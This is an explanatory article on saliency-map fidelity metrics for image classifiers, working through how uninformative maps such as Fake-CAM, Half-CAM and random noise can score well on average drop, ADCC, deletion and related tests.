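# When uninformative saliency maps score well on fidelity metrics

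## Saliency maps, fidelity metrics and uninformative baselines

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, assigns each pixel of an image, or each token (word or piece of a word) of a text, a number for how much it supposedly mattered to a model's output. People usually display these maps as heatmaps over a photograph, with red on a dog's face, for example, and blue on the lawn. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. People who want to rely on a map therefore need a way to tell good maps from bad ones, which is the purpose of fidelity metrics. To compute one, a researcher alters the input according to the map, runs the model again and turns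 the change in its output into a score.

An easy way to test the metric itself is to score a map that wasn't derived from the model, such as random noise. Such a map carries no information about what the model used, so it should score worse than the real methods. In several published experiments, it scores as well or better. For instance, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) made a map that is constant except for one corner pixel. On the VGG-16 image classifier, it beat every real method in their comparison on two popular metrics.

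### Computing a class activation map

Many of these experiments concern one family of maps, class activation maps or CAMs, which researchers compute from the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, called channels, and the numbers in a channel (its activations) are high where the image contains some visual pattern, perhaps fur or a wheel rim. A CAM for a class, say "dog", is a weighted sum of those grids:

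CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Here Aₖ is the k-th channel, αₖ is its weight for the class, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result has only as many cells as the layer, so the last step is to upsample it to the size of the image.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a step that averages each channel to a single number, and one further layer of weights turns those numbers into class scores. The paper used those weights as the αₖ, with no ReLU. For such a network, the cells of the map add up to the class score, apart from a fixed scaling, so the map is a true breakdown of that score over the last layer's grid.

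Most networks have a different design. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore took the weights from gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score before the network converts it to a probability, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if the value of one cell in the channel increased slightly, and averaging the derivatives gives one weight per channel. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the evidence that raises the class score, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. On VGG-16 the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a standard 224-pixel image. The smooth contours of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from interpolation between those blocks.

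These weights can be a poor approximation. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out that using a single average per channel assumes the channel matters equally everywhere in the image. That assumption is reasonable when the object fills the frame but doubtful for a small tumour in a brain scan, so someone has to check whether the map still reflects the network.

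### Fidelity and plausibility

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, as how well an explanation agrees with the way the model works. A high-fidelity map gives large values to features whose removal greatly lowers the model's confidence, and small values to the others. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to people, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning.

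A saliency map can look right without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps of well-known saliency methods with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes of brightness. The filter uses neither the model nor its training data, but its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, so someone judging by eye would have accepted it. A faithful map can also look wrong. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a network that may have learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. A faithful map would then highlight the grass, and most viewers would think the map was broken.

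(Usefulness is a further matter. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis, reports that when real users worked with saliency maps, the maps were good enough to expose biases in simple settings and of little help in complex ones.)

The cow example also explains why nobody has a known correct saliency map for real photographs. Annotators can draw a box around a car, but they can't mark what the network used to decide that it was a car, which depends on the network's internal computation and may well include the road. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point with a handwritten 3. A mask over the whole digit correctly locates it but doesn't show which strokes, or which missing strokes, separate a 3 from an 8.

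Researchers have tried to work around the lack of a known correct saliency map. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, made by covering patches of the image and recording the change in the class score. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 with these, compared with 0.168 for an older gradient method, Guided Backpropagation. But an occlusion map is itself a saliency map, so the comparison mostly shifts the question to whether the occlusion map is correct. Tomsett and colleagues generated artificial images from rules so that they would know the correct map in advance, but they could do this only with very simple models and learned little about larger ones. Researchers are therefore left with indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the same situation for text,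 where researchers cannot directly observe the decision process and fall back on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

### Deletion, insertion, AOPC, average drop and average increase

Petsiuk and colleagues defined the deletion score. Take an image and remove its pixels in the order the map gives, most important first. Write s₀ for the model's score on the intact image (usually the probability of the class it predicted) and sₖ for its score after k of L equal steps. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, which the trapezoid rule gives as

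Deletion = (1/L) Σₖ₌₁…L (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2

If the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels the model depends on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small, so lower is better. The insertion score starts instead from an empty or blurred image, restores the most important pixels first, and takes the area under the resulting probability curve, so higher is better.

The network needs a number in every position, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with, for example, black, the mean colour, a random colour or the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the picture. This replacement is the fill value. Papers often call it the "baseline", which is confusing because the control methods in a comparison are also called baselines.

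Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion. They chose a blur for insertion because restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create evidence that was never in the photograph. An oval region on grey, for example, may look like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has fewer sharp edges. They avoided blur for deletion because it hardly works there, since a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They also found that the blurred canvas gave every method a higher insertion score, so two papers' scores are comparable only if their fill values match. Distribution shift is a deeper concern, since an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

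The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is older. Samek and colleagues defined it in 2015 as

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σₖ₌₀…L (s₀ − sₖ), averaged over all images

AOPC comes in two versions. Under MoRF (most relevant first), a larger value is better because the score should fall quickly. Under LeRF (least relevant first), a smaller value is better because removing irrelevant pixels should have little effect. Samek and colleagues removed blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, filled them with random colours and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. If they had continued through the whole image, MoRF AOPC would have been roughly s₀ minus the deletion score. The two metrics are closely related and differ in practice mainly in where the removal stops.

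Average drop and average increase work differently. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiplied the image by the map, pixel by pixel, so that a pixel with map value 1 stays as it is and one with value 0 goes black. Let yᵢ be the model's confidence on the full image i and oᵢ its confidence on the multiplied image, for N images. Then

Average drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − oᵢ) / yᵢ

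Average increase = (100/N) Σᵢ 1(oᵢ > yᵢ)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%. Lower is better for the drop and higher for the increase. The name "average increase" is a little misleading, since the metric is the share of images on which confidence rises and ignores by how much. The pair can also disagree. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own method had the smaller average drop (19.53 against 28.54 for Grad-CAM), while Grad-CAM had the higher average increase (21.43 against 18.96).

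For uninformative maps, it matters a good deal whether a metric depends on the map's values or only on the order in which they rank the pixels. Deletion, insertion and AOPC depend only on the order, so doubling every value in the map doesn't change the score. Average drop and average increase depend on the values themselves, and therefore on how much of the picture the map leaves visible.

### What researchers report in 2026

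*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM methods. Its table of metrics in the literature includes deletion, insertion, average drop and average increase, but not AOPC, at least under that name.

Deletion and insertion appear to be the default fidelity metrics. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) calls them standard, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports both, and they are now also used for video. Papers differ in how they fill the missing pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the mean of each colour channel for both metrics, whereas *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on tuberculosis images, uses the channel mean for deletion and a Gaussian blur for insertion.

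Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say that average drop and average increase have been widely adopted, but they report neither because of a flaw that other researchers identified in 2024. They use deletion and insertion instead, while cautioning that these metrics also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains video classifiers, proves that insertion favours larger masks when nearly all map values are close to 0 or 1, and argues that deletion is resistant to this effect.

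### A zero point for the deletion score

Suppose an image consists of four patches in a row, A to D, and the model's score is the sum of their contributions. A adds 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2 and D 0.1, so the full image scores 1.0 and an empty one scores 0. The correct map ranks the patches A, B, C, D.

| Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (true order) | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 |
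| Random order, on average | 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.50 |
| D, C, B, A (reverse order) | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.625 |

For the true order, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.8, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05. They sum to 1.5, and a quarter of that is 0.375. No order does better, so the best possible deletion score here is well above zero, and a reader who saw only 0.375 could not tell that the map was perfect.

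The random order provides the missing baseline. On average, it removes a quarter of the total at each step, which gives a straight line with an area of 0.50. This is the expected score for a map that contains no information about the model. A score of 0.45 would be 40% of the way from chance to the best possible order, and a score of 0.55 would be worse than chance.

The zero point is the average over many random draws, because a single draw can score well by chance. The four patches have 24 possible orders, and 11 of them, including the true order, score below 0.50. A constant map can also score well by chance. It gives every patch the same value, so the order depends on the software's tie-breaking rule, and in this example a left-to-right rule would give the map a perfect 0.375.

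In the toy model, the zero point falls exactly halfway between the full and the empty score because the contributions add up. This isn't guaranteed in real networks, so researchers have to measure the zero point for each network, dataset and fill value. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random row in its table of insertion scores from 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On one network, the random row scored 0.233, and the method from Petsiuk and colleagues, which probes the model with random masks, scored 0.546. Occlusion scored 0.154, which readers could not recognize as below chance without the random row.

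### Kinds of uninformative map

An uninformative map is one made without using the model. A real method might beat random noise, the obvious choice, merely because its heatmaps are smooth or favour the middle of the image. Other controls match real heatmaps on some of these features.

| Map | How to make it | Why use it as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, or a random removal order | Draw every value at random | Gives the chance level |
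| Constant map | Use the same value everywhere | Contains no ranking, so any good score comes from how much of the image stays visible or from tie-breaking |
| Centred blob | High values in the middle, fading outwards | Photographers tend to centre their subject; the blob measures how far that habit alone will go |
| Edge filter | Run a filter such as Sobel over the image | Follows the image's contours, as many gradient maps do |
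| Randomly placed heatmap | Put a smooth spot at an arbitrary position | Can match a CAM in size and smoothness, with only the location left to chance |

An uninformative map can still be close to correct on a particular image. If a network recognises dogs by their faces, and the face is in the middle of the frame, a centred blob will overlap heavily with the correct map and deserves a decent score on that image. The blob is uninformative because it doesn't depend on the model, so it would be in the same place for a network that used the lawn instead.

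Some researchers have tried to judge saliency methods by axioms, mathematical properties that a good explanation should have. Tomsett and colleagues note that a constant map, which has the same value on every pixel, meets several of them. Although it is useless, it is conservative, continuous and implementation-invariant, which means that two networks computing the same function get the same map. In their view, fidelity can't follow from axioms, and researchers have to estimate it by experiment on the actual model and data.

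### Validity and reliability

Trust in those experiments depends on the metric's validity and reliability, two properties that Tomsett and colleagues borrow from psychological testing. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, since bathroom scales stuck at 70 kg give consistent readings without measuring anyone's weight.

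Reliability is easier to test because it needs no correct answer. Tomsett and colleagues check whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next. They summarise this with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when the order is always the same and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. They also check whether different metrics agree about the same maps.

Validity is harder to test directly, because real photographs have no true maps to compare the metric's scores with. Fidelity may not even be a single property. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In one of their examples, the criteria are sufficiency (whether the selected features support the prediction by themselves) and comprehensiveness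 (whether the prediction suffers without them). Insertion is closer to sufficiency and deletion to comprehensiveness, so if a map scores well on one metric and badly on the other, neither metric is necessarily flawed.

Uninformative maps partly make up for the lack of a known correct map. Nobody knows the correct map for a photograph of a dog, but a noise map clearly did not come from the model, so it should rank last. This expectation assumes that the real methods in the comparison carry at least some correct information. A method that ranked the four patches backwards would deserve its score of 0.625, and noise should beat it.

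In 2015, Samek and colleagues included random orders as a control and found that the maps from one gradient method fell below the random curve on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. On photographs from MIT Places, which supplied the classifier's training data, the same method at first did clearly better than random. They attributed the SUN397 result to the maps, because gradients are a poor guide on images unlike the network's training data, but a faulty metric could have produced the same curve.

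## Fake-CAM and Half-CAM: near-constant maps with near-perfect scores

Poppi and colleagues built a near-constant map, Fake-CAM, to test average drop and average increase. Because the map is certainly worthless, a good score would have to come from a flaw in the metric, which avoids the ambiguity of the SUN397 result.

### How Fake-CAM works

Fake-CAM is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map turns the top-left pixel black and leaves the rest unchanged.

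Poppi and colleagues present it as a CAM whose weights ignore the model's confidence. Each channel gets a grid of weights, all equal to 1/N for N channels, with a zero in the corner. (Taken literally, this recipe gives the average of the channels, which would vary across the image. But the paper states that the map is 1 almost everywhere, and the published scores fit only a map of ones.)

The paper doesn't explain the black corner pixel, but the pixel prevents a division by zero when the map is rescaled. Evaluation code often rescales a map so that its values run from 0 to 1, dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest values. That difference is zero for a constant map. With one corner pixel at 0, the map already runs from 0 to 1, so rescaling leaves the other pixels at 1.

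The other problem is average increase, which counts only images on which the model's confidence rises. Multiplying an image by ones leaves the image and the confidence unchanged, so a map of ones would have a perfect average drop of 0 but the worst possible average increase, also 0. Blacking out one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image raises the average increase above 40%.

### Average drop and average increase on six networks

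Poppi and colleagues used the whole ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, because earlier papers had tested on random selections that nobody could fully replicate. They ran six convolutional networks and took every CAM from the last convolutional layer. They tested five real methods on VGG-16 and four on the other networks, where XGrad-CAM is equivalent to Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM was always the best real method on both metrics. It multiplies the image by one channel at a time and weights each channel by the model's resulting confidence. This is close to what average drop and average increase measure, which may partly explain why it does so well on them.

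| Network | Average drop, Fake-CAM | Average drop, Score-CAM | Average increase, Fake-CAM | Average increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

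Fake-CAM has the best average drop in every comparison, by a factor of about 20 or more, because the model receives almost the original image and its confidence hardly changes. Average drop does not measure how much of the image the map leaves visible. A method can therefore improve its score by finding the important region or by hiding less, and hiding almost nothing gives the best score.

In Poppi and colleagues' table, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on average drop for all six networks, but on average increase for only four. They write that it wins on both metrics for every network, yet Score-CAM has the higher average increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, by 4 to 5 percentage points. With 50,000 images, the sampling error of such a percentage is only about 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Grad-CAM++ is also ahead of Fake-CAM on ResNeXt-101, at 42.63 against 42.43, but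 that difference is too small to mean much.

Fake-CAM's average increase stays between 42% and 48% because the metric records only the direction of a change in confidence, not its size. One black pixel in a corner changes the confidence slightly and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. The values fall a little short of 50%, perhaps because the confidence for some photographs is already rounded to 1 and cannot rise.

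A real map can raise the model's confidence on more than half of the images if it hides things that were lowering it, such as a second object. This may be how Score-CAM overtakes Fake-CAM on the two deepest networks. Only Fake-CAM's average drop is near the ideal. The highest possible average increase is 100, so the paper overstates the result when it describes Fake-CAM's scores on both metrics as "almost ideal".

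### How map size affects the real methods

The weakness that Fake-CAM exploits can also affect comparisons between real methods, because they too differ in how much of the picture they leave visible. Poppi and colleagues recorded the mean value of each method's maps, which they call complexity. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a complexity of 22.24% and an average drop of 32.99. The other three methods had complexities of 42% to 44% and average drops between 8.61 and 15.21. Grad-CAM had the lowest complexity and the largest average drop on all five ResNet and ResNeXt networks.

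The three methods with larger maps may be better at finding what the network used, or their maps may just hide less of the image. Average drop can't distinguish between these explanations, and a reader who sees only that score doesn't know that both are possible.

Map size alone doesn't explain the differences in average drop, though. On VGG-16, Score-CAM's maps were smaller than those of Grad-CAM++ (20.27% against 26.33%), yet its average drop was also lower (26.13 against 32.88). Score-CAM hid more of the image but reduced the model's confidence less, so it presumably kept more relevant pixels.

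One remedy is to limit the number of positive pixels in the map before multiplying it by the image, as *Shap-CAM* (2022) does when computing average drop and average increase. Such a limit would remove most of Fake-CAM's pixels, and the map contains no information about which ones to keep.

### Deletion, insertion and the order of tied pixels

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so a map can't score better by having high values everywhere. Poppi and colleagues report both metrics as percentages.

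| Network | Deletion, Fake-CAM | Deletion, real methods | Insertion, Fake-CAM | Insertion, real methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 32.87 | 8.82 to 11.59 | 35.70 | 14.95 to 47.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 31.12 | 10.76 to 13.43 | 33.44 | 41.47 to 46.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.06 | 13.33 to 17.49 | 38.72 | 48.48 to 54.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.66 | 14.32 to 18.66 | 41.64 | 47.47 to 59.57 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 41.67 | 15.59 to 20.73 | 43.31 | 50.30 to 57.92 |
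| ResNeXt-101 | 48.90 | 17.30 to 20.47 | 46.79 | 61.04 to 64.16 |

On deletion, where lower scores are better, Fake-CAM comes last on every network, with at least twice the score of the worst real method. It also comes last on insertion for five networks, but on VGG-16 it scores 35.70 and beats three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56.

That result needs some care because 50,175 of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so their order came from the software's rule for ties. The pseudocode that Petsiuk and colleagues published for deletion removes the "next N pixels" according to the map and gives no such rule. A program that sorts the pixels might leave ties in reading order, starting with the top row, reverse that order, or use whatever arrangement its sorting algorithm produces. The paper that reports Fake-CAM's scores doesn't specify which order was used.

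The choice can change the score a great deal. InterpretDL, a software library with its own version of both metrics, uses thresholds instead of sorting pixels. By default it computes 20 thresholds from the map's percentiles, from the 95th down to the lowest value, and at each step it greys out the pixels strictly above the threshold. For Fake-CAM, the top 19 thresholds all equal 1. No pixel is above 1, so the photograph stays intact until the last step, which greys out everything except the corner.

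The library then averages 21 probabilities, 20 of which come from the untouched photograph. The deletion score is therefore about 95% of the model's full confidence, which is nearly the worst possible. For insertion, 19 of the 21 images are blank and two are almost complete, so the score is roughly a tenth of the full confidence, which is also very poor. A program that removed the tied pixels row by row would give the same map middling scores.

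Ties matter for real maps too. The ReLU step in a CAM sets every negative cell to zero, and the pixels in a large block of zeros have no order. Deletion and insertion tests both reach these pixels last. The model's confidence may already be low by then in a deletion test, but much of the insertion curve depends on them if the highlighted region isn't enough for the model to recognise the object.

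Comparing the deletion and insertion scores helps show whether an order is informative. In the four-patch example, where the contributions add up, the two scores of any order sum to the score of the full image, because each patch missing from one curve is present in the other. An informative order gives an insertion score well above the deletion score, while an uninformative order gives no gap on average.

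Real networks aren't so neatly additive, and the fill values may differ, but Fake-CAM's scores are similar to these. Its insertion and deletion scores are within 3 points of each other on every network. For real methods, the gap is at least 28 points on the five ResNet and ResNeXt networks. On VGG-16, it is 8 points for Grad-CAM and 3.4 for XGrad-CAM, compared with 2.8 for Fake-CAM. Fake-CAM has the smallest gap on all six networks. Its better insertion score than Grad-CAM's is therefore probably due as much to weak Grad-CAM maps on VGG-16 as to a weakness in the metric.

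*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) criticises deletion and insertion because they use only the order of the saliency values and ignore the values themselves. A map that marks one small region strongly can get the same score as a map that spreads nearly equal values over the whole picture, although a person would draw different conclusions from the two heatmaps. Poppi and colleagues therefore wanted a metric that used the values and still penalised maps for highlighting more of the picture.

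### ADCC and its penalty for map size

Poppi and colleagues proposed Average DCC, or ADCC, which combines average drop with two other quantities.

Complexity is the mean value of the map, from 0 to 1. (The paper writes it as the sum of all the values, but the scores make sense only if that sum is divided by the number of pixels.) Lower is better, because a good explanation is supposed to contain the fewest pixels needed to explain the prediction.

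Coherency compares the method's map for an image with its map for the same image multiplied by the first map. The reasoning is that if the first map kept the right features, the second should be the same. Coherency is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled so that 0 means exactly opposite and 1 means identical up to brightness and contrast.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop turned around so that higher is always better:

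ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the coherency is 0.9383, the complexity 0.2027 and the average drop 0.2613. The three fractions are 1.066, 1.254 and 1.354, which sum to 3.674. Dividing 3 by this sum gives 0.817, which matches the 81.66% the paper reports.

Fake-CAM has a perfect coherency of 1, because it ignores its input and gives the same map for any image. It also has almost no average drop. But its complexity is 50,175/50,176, so 1 − complexity is 1/50,176, and the middle fraction is 50,176. ADCC becomes 3 divided by about 50,178, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01 in the paper's table. The table gives percentages, so the real methods on the same scale score between 46 and 82. (The code that Poppi and colleagues released returns ADCC on a scale from 0 to 1, where Fake-CAM would score about 0.00006.)

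The harmonic mean is essential here because it can never exceed three times its smallest component, so one very low value keeps the total low. An arithmetic mean of the same three numbers would give Fake-CAM 66.6 on VGG-16, ahead of Grad-CAM at 62.4 and XGrad-CAM at 59.7.

Neither coherency nor average drop penalizes Fake-CAM, so its low ADCC score comes entirely from complexity. The paper notes that coherency is highest when a method doesn't respond to changes in the image, which is true of every fixed map, including a centred blob or a single noise pattern reused for all photographs. A map could therefore score well on ADCC by lowering its complexity without hiding any of the image.

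### Half-CAM

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) built a map that does this, called Half-CAM, in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Every pixel is 0.5 except two, one set to 0 and the other to 1. These two pixels presumably serve the same purpose as Fake-CAM's corner. The team rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1, and the two pixels keep the rest at 0.5.

Multiplying a photograph by Half-CAM dims it evenly. Nothing disappears, and a network that copes with differences in brightness will still recognise the object. If it loses no confidence at all, the three components are

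- coherency 1, because the map never changes
- complexity 0.5
- average drop 0

and ADCC = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

A score of 75 would put Half-CAM at about the level of real methods, most of which score between 70 and 79 in the tables of Poppi and colleagues. On ResNet-18, it would rank second, behind Score-CAM at 77.30. On VGG-16, it would beat three of the five real methods, and on ResNet-50 it would come last, just behind Grad-CAM at 75.27.

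A zero drop is an idealisation, since dimming usually lowers a network's confidence somewhat, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Half-CAM would score 0.73 with an average drop of 10% and 0.68 with a drop of 30%.

The weakness is that complexity measures brightness and area together. A map at half strength over the whole picture has the same complexity as a map at full strength over half of it, but only the full-strength map hides anything. A dimmer constant map might score even higher, because a value of 0.25 everywhere lowers complexity to 0.25 and raises the highest possible ADCC to 0.90. The network's confidence could fall by 40% on the darkened pictures and the map would still match Half-CAM's 0.75.

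Domeniconi and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, VGG-11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny. They compared real methods, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, with three trivial maps: Half-CAM, uniform noise between 0 and 1, and a map of ones with a single zero, which is in effect Fake-CAM. Half-CAM scored comparably to the real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

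The noise map has the same complexity as Half-CAM, 0.5 on average, but multiplying a photograph by noise covers it in speckle, which disrupts a classifier much more than uniform dimming does. New noise drawn for the multiplied image would also be uncorrelated with the original noise, so coherency would be poor. Someone who tested ADCC with noise alone could easily conclude that uninformative maps can't score well on it.

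### ARCC and what it inherits from ROAD

Domeniconi and colleagues traced the problem to average drop and replaced it. Their metric, ARCC, has the same form as ADCC with a different third component:

ARCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD )

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, is an existing removal test that fills the missing pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. This version removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The ROAD score is the model's confidence with the least relevant pixels removed minus its confidence with the most relevant removed, averaged over the four amounts. A good map gives a large difference, because removing irrelevant pixels lowers the model's confidence less than removing relevant ones.

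For a constant map, "most relevant" and "least relevant" are arbitrary labels, so the difference should average near zero. If it is 0.02 for Half-CAM, the fractions are 1, 2 and 50, and ARCC is about 0.06, compared with 0.75 under ADCC. In the experiment on 1,000 photographs, all three trivial maps scored low on both ARCC and ROAD alone.

Domeniconi and colleagues prefer the combination to ROAD alone because ROAD, like deletion, depends only on the order of the pixels. They raised every value in one Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which keeps that order but turns 0.1 into 0.75, so a compact spot spreads over most of the image. ROAD remained at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They also compared the metrics on artificial images with known correct maps, where average drop agreed least with the truth.

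ARCC is a clear improvement on ADCC, but almost all of its protection against uninformative maps comes from ROAD. Coherency still gives a perfect score to any map that ignores the image, and a fixed map's designer can choose its complexity. Take a small fixed spot in the middle of the frame with a complexity of 0.1. If photographers' habit of centring their subjects gives that spot a ROAD score of 0.3, its ARCC is 3 / (1 + 1.11 + 3.33), or 0.55. Domeniconi and colleagues did not include a centred spot among their trivial maps, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

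Real methods don't always reach 0.55. With CAMs from the shallowest stage of each network, which are detailed but noisy, Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.22 on VGG-11 and 0.15 on Swin-Tiny, and the standard deviations across photographs were larger than those averages. A low ARCC is therefore weak evidence that a map is trivial, especially for a single photograph.

Through ROAD, ARCC also depends on how software breaks ties. If a program leaves tied pixels in reading order, removing pixels from one end of the list takes out the top of the picture, and removing them from the other end takes out the bottom. For a constant map, ROAD then measures whether the top or the bottom of a photograph affects the model's output more. The differences may cancel over many photographs, but they need not be zero for a single one.

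ROAD falls below zero if a map ranks the pixels backwards, but a harmonic mean makes sense only for positive numbers. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.5, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 − 2) = 3, on a scale that should stop at 1. The paper gives no rule for this case, so anyone who implements ARCC has to decide how to handle negative scores, perhaps by setting them to zero.

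ROAD also takes more computation than average drop, because this version of it runs the model on eight altered images per photograph instead of one, and each needs its own fill.

### Average drop in current papers

ADCC and ARCC are both available to researchers. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for sharpening a network's coarse internal grids, scores its maps with ADCC and calls it a more comprehensive assessment than the separate metrics. The software package on PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* page now includes ARCC alongside ROAD and a metric that multiplies the image by the map. (The package's combined ROAD score divides the difference by two, while the formula in the ARCC paper doesn't, so readers shouldn't compare ROAD scores from the two directly.)

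Papers still report average drop and average increase with no measure of map size. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, for example, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) introduced ADAPT-CAM, which adjusts its settings to each image. They tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with deletion, insertion, average drop and average increase.

On DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, ADAPT-CAM was barely ahead on the two metrics that use only the order of the pixels. Its insertion score was 0.582 against 0.578 for the next best method, and its deletion score was 0.089 against 0.092. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors. ADAPT-CAM was clearly ahead on the other two metrics, with an average drop of 16.8 against 38.9 for the next best method and an average increase of 34.6 against 18.6. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

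Maps that simply leave more of the picture visible would produce this combination of little change in the order-based scores and a large gain in the others. Better-placed values could also produce it. The mean value of each method's maps would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

The results on transformers are harder to attribute to map size. On DINOv2, ADAPT-CAM's deletion score was 0.104, compared with 0.315 for the next best method, and hiding less of the image can't produce that result. ADAPT-CAM's lead on average drop was small there, 7.3 against 8.8. The deletion result is therefore better evidence for the method than the large gains in average drop on the convolutional networks.

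A Fake-CAM row in the table would have shown that a near-constant map can outscore the methods being compared. On ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM had an average drop of 19.12 and an average increase of 25.80, the best of the seven methods on both metrics. In the experiment by Poppi and colleagues, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.38 and an average increase of 47.54 on the same type of network.

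## Random noise that outranks Grad-CAM on the deletion test

Uninformative maps can score well on deletion, even though Fake-CAM came last on it for all six networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) scored 14 real methods on deletion, and random noise had a better average than eight of them, including Grad-CAM.

### Noise in seventh place out of 16

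Nieradzik and colleagues added two controls to the 14 methods, uniform noise and the output of the Canny edge detector. They ran five convolutional networks on each of three datasets (ImageNet, a set of cat and dog photographs, and chest X-rays), for 15 pairs of dataset and network. They used black as the fill value for deletion.

The table shows nine of the 16 maps, with scores averaged over the 15 pairs.

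| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Spread of the deletion score | Insertion from black (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.266 | 0.353 | 0.521 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.708 |
| Gradients | 0.293 | 0.314 | 0.371 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.319 | 0.561 |
| Uniform noise | 0.302 | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.148 | 0.694 |
| Canny edges | 0.332 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
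| Score-CAM | 0.337 | 0.177 | 0.661 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.427 | 0.188 | 0.598 |

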